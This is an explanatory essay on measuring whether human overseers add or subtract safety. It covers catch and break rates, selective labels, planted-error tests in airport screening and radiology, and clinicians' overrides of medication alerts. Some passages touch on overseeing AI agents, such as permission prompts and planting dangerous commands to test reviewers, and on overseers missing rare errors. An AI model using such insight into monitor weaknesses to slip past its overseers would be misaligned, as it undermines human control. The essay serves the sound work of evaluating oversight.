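# Do Human Overseers Add or Subtract Safety, and How Would We Know?

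## What would it mean for a human overseer to add safety?

Human oversight means assigning people to catch and correct the mistakes of automated systems. For example, a radiologist checks a scan that software has already marked, or a programmer approves the commands of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour poses a risk. It judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), also ties effectiveness to outcomes, and warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve them.

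An overseer is a person who can stop, change or reverse what an automated system decides or does. Many people with impressive titles lack this power. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

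The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

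Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch, or how many correct outputs they may wrongly override. An organisation could give its overseers every power the article lists and still get worse decisions than the machine would have made alone. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) observes that mandating oversight does not settle whether it achieves its goals.

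### Four ways to oversee a machine

Overseers commonly approve actions beforehand, watch and interrupt, review afterwards, or respond when the system prompts them. The arrangement matters because it determines what happens when the overseer does nothing.

If a person must approve each action, the machine can't act until they do. For example, an agent that shows a permission prompt, a request to approve its next action, waits until somebody answers. The overseer therefore has a chance to catch every error, but may also interfere with any correct action.

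When an overseer's role is to watch and interrupt, the machine carries on by default unless they step in, as with a safety driver in a self-driving car. The overseer has little time to decide, and the evidence is often ambiguous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this kind of monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

A person who reviews a decision afterwards can correct it only once it has taken effect. Content moderation on large platforms often works this way. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) describes how EU platform law brings in "appropriately qualified staff" only after the initial decision, which a machine may have made. A reviewer can restore a deleted post a week later, but can't undo the effects of its absence during that week, and some harms, such as a car crash, can't be reversed at all.

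Finally, a system can refer cases to a person, usually those in which its confidence is low. This saves labour, but the overseer sees only the cases the system refers. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that systems will hand over control in unusual situations. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer. If a system refers 40% of its errors and the overseer corrects 80% of those, the overseer corrects 32% of all errors. Even a flawless overseer could correct no more than 40%.

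Systems that only recommend raise the same question. When police in Durham, England, introduced a risk-scoring tool in 2017, officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the score. Accepting a recommendation amounts to leaving the system's output alone, while deciding otherwise is an override, meaning a decision to replace or block that output.

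### Rescues and breaks

In each case the system is right or wrong, and the overseer leaves its output or changes it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) separates the four combinations because an overseer's willingness to follow a machine is different from the quality of the resulting decisions. For a task with two possible answers, the outcomes and their shares of all decisions are as follows, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the overseer's catch rate and *b* their break rate.

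| | Overseer leaves the output | Overseer changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct output stands: (1 − e)(1 − b) | Break: (1 − e)b |
| **System wrong** | Missed error: e(1 − c) | Rescue: ec |

An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong outcome into a right one, and a break if it does the reverse. The catch rate is the share of the system's *errors* that the overseer corrects, and the break rate is the share of its *correct outputs* that the overseer makes wrong. Override precision is the share of overrides that are rescues. Much of the literature uses different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

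The overseer's net contribution is rescues minus breaks. Per decision, that is

**e·c − (1 − e)·b**

Setting this to zero gives e·c = b − e·b, so the break-even error rate is e = b/(b + c). If all mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer does more harm than good when the system errs less often than this.

Suppose an overseer corrects half of a system's errors and spoils one in twenty of its correct outputs, so that c = 50% and b = 5%. If the system has a 20% error rate, then over 1,000 decisions the overseer corrects 100 of its 200 errors and spoils 40 of its 800 correct outputs, and accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If the system has a 1% error rate, the same overseer corrects 5 of its 10 errors but spoils about 50 of its 990 correct outputs, and accuracy falls from 99% to roughly 94.5%. The overseer breaks even when the system's error rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

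Override precision drops from 71% to 9% even though the overseer has not become any worse at the job. The improved machine makes fewer errors for the overseer to correct and produces more correct outputs for the overseer to spoil. To improve on this machine's results, an overseer who catches half the errors would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

In practice, catch and break rates also change as the system does. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of supervising AI output, notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so overseers may become less watchful as a system becomes more accurate. If the catch rate in the example fell to 25%, the break-even point would rise to about 17%. The break rate might also fall as people get used to a system that is nearly always right, and the formula cannot predict which effect will be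 larger.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes directly. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and were shown an AI's verdict on each. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings on which the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, with rescues making up 9.7% of all trials and breaks 20.8%. That implies a catch rate of about 39%, a break rate of about 28% and a break-even error rate near 42%. The AI's actual error rate was below that, at 25%, so participants lowered accuracy from 75% to about 64%. They had some experience with used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so we can't assume the loss would be the same size with trained overseers.

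Mishra and colleagues showed some participants only the AI's overall verdict. These participants caught 43.8% of its errors and reached 61.8% accuracy. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. They caught only 35.4% of the errors but reached 66.9% accuracy, because they wrongly rejected fewer of the AI's correct verdicts (22.6% against 32.2%). The difference in catch rates could be due to chance. Even so, ranking the displays by catch rate would have favored the one that led to lower accuracy.

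How often people override an AI is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only correct answers, to 100%, if they override only errors.

With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither a rescue nor a break. The formula still works if the catch rate includes only the errors that the overseer corrects. Outside the laboratory, a bigger obstacle is that once someone has overridden a machine, we usually can't see what would have happened otherwise.

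The same trade-off applies to adding a second overseer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each has the 50% catch rate and 5% break rate from above, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 75% of false matches but also reject 9.75% of true ones. This raises the break-even error rate from 9.1% to 11.5%. The second check may still be well worth it if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing a match.

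### When mistakes differ in cost

Most real mistakes differ in how much harm they cause, so the calculation has to weight rescues and breaks by harm instead of just counting them. If R is the average harm that a rescue prevents and B is the average harm that a break causes, the net contribution is e·c·R − (1 − e)·b·B. In the example with a 1% error rate, breaks outnumber rescues by about ten to one, so the overseer helps if the average rescue prevents more than ten times the harm that the average break causes.

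A single severe error can determine whether the overseer adds safety. Over 10,000 decisions, that system makes 100 errors. Suppose 99 of them cause one unit of harm each and the other causes 1,000, while each break causes one unit. The overseer's breaks then cause 495 units of harm. Catching half of the ordinary errors prevents about 50 units, and an even chance of catching the severe one prevents another 500 on average. The overseer therefore reduces the total expected harm, even though nine in ten overrides are wrong.

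This is the best argument for keeping people over very accurate machines, but it relies on a weak assumption, that the overseer catches severe errors as readily as trivial ones. If their chance of catching the severe error drops below about 45%, the same overseer does more harm than good. An average catch rate is a poor guide to that chance because it mostly reflects small, obvious slips.

The harm from overriding a correct decision depends on what the override does. A doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one endangers a patient. A programmer who refuses a harmless command from an agent usually just delays a colleague by a few minutes. Giving that delay the same weight as rescuing a database would make a careful overseer look dangerous. Delays can be unsafe, though. Holding up a correct order for an urgent drug can harm a patient, and braking hard on a motorway for an obstacle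 that isn't there can cause a crash.

Review takes time even when the overseer changes nothing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) implies that review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. The error rate after review is the missed errors plus the breaks, e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b, so the reduction from e is the overseer's net contribution per decision. An overseer who adds 6 points of accuracy is therefore worth having only where an error costs more than about 17 times as much as a review.

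On these terms, even a perfect checker is worth using only if errors are frequent enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. Checking a draft took nine lookups, each with a stated time of 3 minutes, and an error that slipped through meant a loss of 10 hours. The reviewer caught every planted error whenever it checked. Because a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600, full checking saved time on average only when the error rate exceeded 4.5%.

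### Better than what?

All of these formulas compare the human-machine pair with the machine alone. Studies often use a different comparison, and the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on which one is used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "augmentation" for a pair that beats the human alone, and "synergy" for a pair that beats both the human alone and the machine alone.

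An experiment that used the same design for several tasks illustrates the gap. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. A company that had relied on human moderators would gain 14 percentage points by adding the AI, while one that already ran the AI by itself would lose 4 by hiring people to oversee it. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%, so the pair did better than either alone.

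A human overseer adds safety to a machine if the two together are safer than the machine alone. Comparing the pair with the human alone helps in deciding whether to give people an AI tool, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this can be the useful comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The strictest test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, and it matters to anyone who can still choose among the human, the machine and the pair. A person can improve on a poor machine and the pair can still do worse than that person would alone.

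In some cases, pairing a human with an AI is never the best choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who imperfectly combines their own knowledge with an AI's advice. In the model, when the AI's information largely overlaps with the person's, the best choice goes directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

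## How can we learn what would have happened without the overseer?

To count rescues and breaks, we need to know what would have happened if the overseer had not intervened. Ordinary records rarely show this. When a safety driver brakes in time, the log may look the same whether the car was about to hit someone or about to stop by itself. Errors the overseer misses do show up as accidents. An overseer who rescues 50 cases and misses five may therefore have a record of five accidents and 50 unexplained interruptions.

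### Selective labels

Sometimes an override removes the evidence needed to judge it. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended. This is the selective labels problem, in which we see outcomes only for cases decided one way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main illustration.

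Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 800 of them, of whom 80 reoffend, and detains the other 200. The court's data would look identical in all four of these cases:

| Detained defendants who would have reoffended | Rescues | Breaks | Catch rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 22% |
| 20 | 20 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 56% | 12% |
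| 200 | 200 | 0 | 71% | 0% |

Judges presumably try to detain riskier people, and we want to know whether they succeed. If we assume that the detained would have reoffended at the same 10% rate as the released, as in the second row, we have already assumed that the judge does no better than a lottery.

A more careful analyst would compare each detained defendant with similar ones who went free. This fails if the judge acted on something missing from the data, such as how the defendant behaved in court, a difficulty that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises. It also fails if judges always detain a certain type of defendant, because then no similar defendants went free. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that we should expect this when experts are confident, and proposes treating their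 consistent decisions as correct. That may be reasonable for training an algorithm, but it can't tell us whether the experts were right.

When a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, we can see what that person does, but we can't see what a detained person would have done if released. Lenient overrides can therefore look bad in a way that harsh ones can't. Child welfare has the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families whom officials chose to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, lending, hiring and content moderation.

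Researchers have six main ways to fill the gap. Each replaces the missing outcome with an assumption.

### Reviewing or replaying the override

The simplest design is expert review, in which specialists examine a sample of overrides and decide which were right. It works if the file contains enough information to tell whether the override was right and the reviewers don't tend to miss the same things as the overseer.

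Hindsight can distort a review of an overseer's decisions. In breast screening, reviewers go back to the earlier scans of women who turned out to have cancer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that estimates of missed cancers from such reviews run from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the reviewers knew about the later diagnosis. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* finds that up to half of cancers show something on an earlier scan, ranging from minor, benign-looking marks to obvious misses. Reviewers should therefore see only what the overseer saw, without the decision or the outcome. They also need a sample of cases that the overseer left alone, because a review of overrides can estimate override precision but can't detect the errors that got through.

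If the situation can be reconstructed, engineers can instead replay it in simulation from the moment of intervention, letting the system carry on without the human. The self-driving car company Waymo has done this with disengagements, when automated driving switches off and a person takes control. If the simulated car crashes and the real one didn't, the takeover was a rescue. If the simulated car drives on safely, the takeover was unnecessary, but it was a break only if it caused harm.

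The main weakness of these replays is that engineers have to assume how a pedestrian or the driver behind would have reacted. The longer a replay runs, the more its result depends on those assumptions. Replays that start from interventions also leave out the errors that the overseer missed. The method can't be used for defendants, because there is no way to replay what a defendant does over the next six months.

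Software agents are easier to study in one respect, because an engineer can restore a copy of the files and run the blocked command there. But an agent may behave differently on each run, so a single replay isn't enough. If 6 of 20 replays end in damage, there is roughly a 30% chance that the overseer's block prevented damage.

### Comparing groups of cases

To avoid having to judge individual overrides, we can randomly assign some cases to the machine with an overseer and others to the machine alone. If we can observe outcomes in both groups, and what happens in one doesn't affect the other, any difference in average outcomes beyond chance is the overseer's net contribution.

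To learn what would have happened without the overseer, somebody has to let the machine act alone. Where law or ethics forbids this, researchers can randomise the machine's advice instead. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and bail recommendation in a random selection of hearings and decided the rest without them. Because the algorithm never decided a case alone, this design shows how its advice affects the judge's decisions but not what the judge's oversight adds.

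Random assignment deals with part of the selective labels problem. Suppose judges without the tool handle 1,000 defendants and release 800, of whom 80 reoffend and 720 don't. Judges with the tool handle another 1,000 and release 780, of whom 60 reoffend and 720 don't. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants in either group wouldn't have reoffended. But because defendants were assigned at random, both groups started with about the same number of people who wouldn't reoffend if released. Both sets of judges released 720 of them, so they must have wrongly detained about the same number too. The judges with the tool therefore made about 20 fewer mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

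This approach doesn't work for the algorithm acting alone, because the algorithm never decided any of the cases. For that comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only upper and lower bounds. Their method also assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. If the same judge hears cases with and without the advice, habits learned from the tool might carry over into hearings without it.

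Trials are also poor at measuring rare disasters. If a system makes a severe error once in 10,000 cases, a trial group of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such error.

Some courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, which is close to an experiment. Because some judges are much stricter than others, researchers can use the defendants a lenient judge releases to estimate what similar people detained by a strict judge would have done had they been released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this method to compare bail judges with an algorithm, and concludes that most of the judges did worse when they overrode it.

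In an example with invented numbers, a judge releases 75% of defendants, and 12% of those released reoffend. For a fair comparison, the algorithm must also release 75%, because detaining more people reduces crime even without better predictions. So the researchers take the 75% of defendants with the lowest risk scores and estimate how many would reoffend if all of them went free. No judge released this whole group, but a strict judge released 70% of it and saw 7% reoffend, a moderate judge released 80% and saw 8%, and a lenient judge released 90% and saw 9%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives 10% reoffending, which is lower than the first judge's 12%.

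The comparison depends on the last step, which is an extrapolation. The lenient judge's record shows that at least 8.1% of the low-risk group would reoffend. Without assumptions about the remaining tenth, the true figure could be anywhere from 8.1% to 18.1%, and we could no longer say whether the judge or the algorithm did better. Angelova and colleagues tried several forms of extrapolation, including one that goes only as far as the most lenient judge and then calculates bounds, and got similar results. The design also assumes that the researchers are measuring what the judges are trying to prevent, and it can rate a judge's overrides only on average, without identifying which ones were right.

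### Running the machine silently

An organisation can also run the machine in the background, recording what it would have done while a person makes the decision without seeing its output. This is cheap, and nobody is subject to an untested system's decisions. The cases where the person and the machine disagree are the ones where the choice between them matters.

The Dane County trial contains an example of silent running, because the researchers had the algorithm's recommendation even for hearings in which the judge didn't see it. In 943 such hearings, the judge and the algorithm disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released the defendant without a deposit where the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the court could observe what happened next. In the other 89, almost a third of the disagreements, the judge demanded cash bail where the algorithm didn't recommend it, so nobody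 learned how the defendant would have behaved without it.

A silent trial also leaves out oversight itself. The person works independently, with no machine output to defer to, so the trial can't measure automation bias. When the judge did see the recommendation, disagreement fell from about 30% of hearings to 24%. Silent trials don't work well for long tasks either. Once a person and an agent choose different first steps, they face different situations, and comparing their later steps means little.

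### Planting errors

With all these designs, it is hard to establish the truth about real cases. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, such as a dangerous command among an AI agent's routine requests, and seeing whether the overseer stops them. The share stopped is an estimate of the catch rate. Planting outputs known to be correct gives an estimate of the break rate. These tests don't measure how often the system makes real errors, so we need that rate from another source to calculate the net contribution.

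Airports have the most established programme of this kind. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener spots something and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold. The method is the same as for human overseers, although these screeners search bags themselves rather than check a machine's verdict.

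Published detection rates are high. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, and cited earlier figures of about 80% to 90%. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, during which detection rose to around 90%. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

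The same airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners with better TIP scores did better on these covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But they overstate how many real threats a screener would find, partly because some of the fictional threats look fake. Screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

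Any catch rate depends on how hard the test is, so a figure such as 90% or 30% means little without a description of what the testers planted. In Buser and colleagues' data, the odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. This may help explain why results vary so widely. In 2017, IFSEC Global's *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%* reported that undercover officers had carried mock weapons through most of the American checkpoints they tested.

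Individual scores also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues estimate that scores needed an average of 214 projections per screener over six months to reach the reliability they recommend for decisions that affect someone's job. Someone also has to collect the results. The US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) had to tell the airport security agency to gather complete data on its X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

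The airport's TIP data include hits and misses, but their biggest gap is the lack of a usable record of false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would therefore get a perfect score.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In an early laboratory experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of all searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of searches.

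Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Cancer's rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it. Still, if anything we would expect radiologists to try harder when they think the patient is real.

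A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a smartphone game about baggage screening. According to Medical Xpress (2013), players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest ones, even though half of all bags contained something to find. The players weren't professionals, but the result suggests that an overseer who catches many trivial errors may still miss a rare severe one.

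When targets are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to report one, with no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found this by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. We should therefore expect the break rate to fall along with the catch rate. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%, but a very accurate machine would make errors less often than that.

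So a test in which half the cases are faulty will probably overstate how many errors the same overseer would catch at work. Planting fewer errors helps, but even a few change the detection rate they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters and planted extra examples. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the better students got at finding it, but they got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. If the same holds for overseers, planting errors will raise their scores by making them better at catching the kinds of error the test's designers thought of, but no better at catching other kinds.

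### Choosing a design

Random assignment is the best choice where it is lawful and the errors are common enough to count. Otherwise, an organisation will usually need at least two designs, one to find the errors that overseers miss and another to check the outputs they change.

| Design | Cost | Realism | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Moderate; takes specialists' time | Real cases, seen afterwards | Hindsight, and blind spots shared with the overseer |
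| Random assignment | High; the law may forbid it | High | Habits carry over between groups; rare disasters seldom appear |
| Stricter and more lenient overseers | Low if good records exist | High | Extrapolation to cases that no overseer let through |
| Replay or simulation | High to build, low per case | As good as the simulator | Wrong guesses about how others would have reacted |
| Silent running | Low | Real cases, but no actual oversight | Leaves out automation bias; some outcomes stay hidden |
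| Planted errors | Moderate and continuing | Depends on how real the errors look | Errors that are too easy or too frequent inflate the catch rate |

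## Are clinicians right when they override medication alerts?

Prescribing software displays a medication alert when an order looks unsafe. Researchers have asked experts to review thousands of clinicians' responses to these alerts, so the alerts are a good test of how much we can learn about an overseer from expert review.

When a clinician orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If the order matches a rule, it shows a warning, and the clinician either changes the order or dismisses the warning, often by picking a reason from a menu. The rules are broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital and found that only 9.7% involved the exact drug listed as an allergy,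 while the rest involved related drugs.

A clinician who dismisses a medication alert is overriding the system's output. The override is a rescue if the warning was mistaken and the patient needed the drug as ordered, and a break if the warning was sound. This oversight is unusual because clinicians are judging a criticism of their own decisions.

To tell rescues from breaks, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, read the patient's chart and decide whether the override was "appropriate". For example, they might accept an overridden allergy alert if the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. The share of overrides they accept is an estimate of override precision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed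 23 studies and found that this share ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

### The same override rate can mean opposite things

One study covered by Poly and colleagues looked at 157,483 alerts shown to clinicians treating outpatients. The clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. Another study followed a 793-bed hospital for three years. Clinicians there overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers accepted about 60% of overrides. Both averages conceal enormous differences between types of alert. (Formulary alerts propose a substitute from a list of preferred drugs.)

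| Alert type | Outpatient alerts overridden | Outpatient overrides judged appropriate | Inpatient overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 85% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Age | 79% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 2.2% |

Outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers accepted 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), from the medical informatics association AMIA, recommends tracking override rates alongside users' feedback.

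With drug allergies, the main problem seems to be the alerts rather than the overrides. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and Seger, 2016) covered more than 150,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode about 80% of them, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug. Many recorded "allergies" are also just side effects. In the Alabama data, nausea and vomiting made up 31% of the recorded reactions behind overridden alerts.

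The figures for kidney alerts vary too much to show that doctors are careless about kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) puts the share of appropriate overrides at 29.4%, more than double the 12% in the table, for outpatients in the same years. In one hospital's intensive care units, reviewers judged 27% of kidney overrides appropriate under an older, customised alert system and 87.5% under its commercial replacement. About half of the overrides under the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old one had shown no alerts. The share probably rose because the new software gave doctors more bad warnings to dismiss, rather than because they had become better at judging kidney risk.

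### Ignoring every alert can look like good judgement

A clinician can have high override precision without reading the alerts, because it depends so heavily on alert quality. The trade outlet EHRIntelligence reported on a hospital study in which clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a dose change. Reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate.

Out of 1,000 such alerts, about 125 would be sound and 875 mistaken. Compared with obeying every alert, dismissing them all would produce 875 rescues and 125 breaks, a large net gain. But the hospital could get the same result by switching the alerts off. The clinicians' catch rate and break rate would both be 100%, so none of the gain would come from telling good warnings from bad.

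Testing whether clinicians can tell which alerts matter requires checking the alerts they accept as well as those they override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 200 overridden alerts and 182 others. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the sample doesn't represent all alerts.

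Frequent bad warnings can also change how people respond to good ones. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as the mental state that results when alerts take too much time and energy, and this state can lead clinicians to dismiss both relevant and irrelevant alerts. People who approve an AI agent's permission prompts face a similar risk.

The Alabama data fit this description well. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, against 98.9% for milder ones. If they were weighing each case, we would expect bigger gaps. The reasons they gave also provide little evidence that they were. In 70% of alerts the patient had already received the drug, but clinicians chose "Allergy information not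 correct" for only 0.4% of overrides. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason.

Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because those patients had received the drug before. They acknowledge that automatic dismissal could also explain their results. That possibility weakens the estimate too, since a patient may have received a drug repeatedly because nobody was reading the warnings. Showing that the patient tolerated the drug would require checking what happened after each dose.

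Clinicians are more selective with some other alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers, shown only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings. They overrode 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for everyone else, and they overrode fewer for patients with the riskier gene variants. Clinicians were clearly responding to differences between patients, but it is less certain that they were right, because having taken a painkiller before doesn't prove that more of it is safe.

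### From appropriate overrides to patient outcomes

Reviewers mostly agree about which overrides are appropriate. In a study of 2,448 overrides in intensive care, two pharmacists gave the same verdict 92% of the time. But they applied the same criteria to the same charts, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Reviewers also often accept "will monitor", one of the most common reasons for an override, as appropriate. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors had monitored the patient.

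A better test is whether patients come to harm. In the same intensive care study, adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. These widely quoted figures are simple averages across five types of alert, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. For drug interactions, which made up about three-quarters of the overrides, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0. The difference is still big, but 52 of the 56 events were only possibly caused by the drug, and an abnormal heart tracing was enough to count as an event. The most serious event was a cardiac arrest, after which the patient died, and the reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

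*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) found a smaller gap. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of about 16,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they examined appropriate. That figure is misleading because they examined all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the other 15,125. They judged one of the 193 appropriate, and 68.7% of the 371. If the 371 were typical, the figure for all overrides would be about 68%.

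Among patients who received the drug, adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the inappropriate overrides caused the whole difference, there was one extra adverse event for about every 20 of them, so most did no detectable harm. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that should not be combined, although a sample that small could easily miss a risk of several per cent.

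None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if the clinician had followed the alert. Inappropriate overrides may simply involve more dangerous drugs or sicker patients. Following an alert can also harm the patient, either through the substitute drug or by leaving an infection untreated.

A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals came closer to an answer by making one alert very hard to override. The alert appeared when clinicians prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, which raises the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the nearly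 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the usual alerts.

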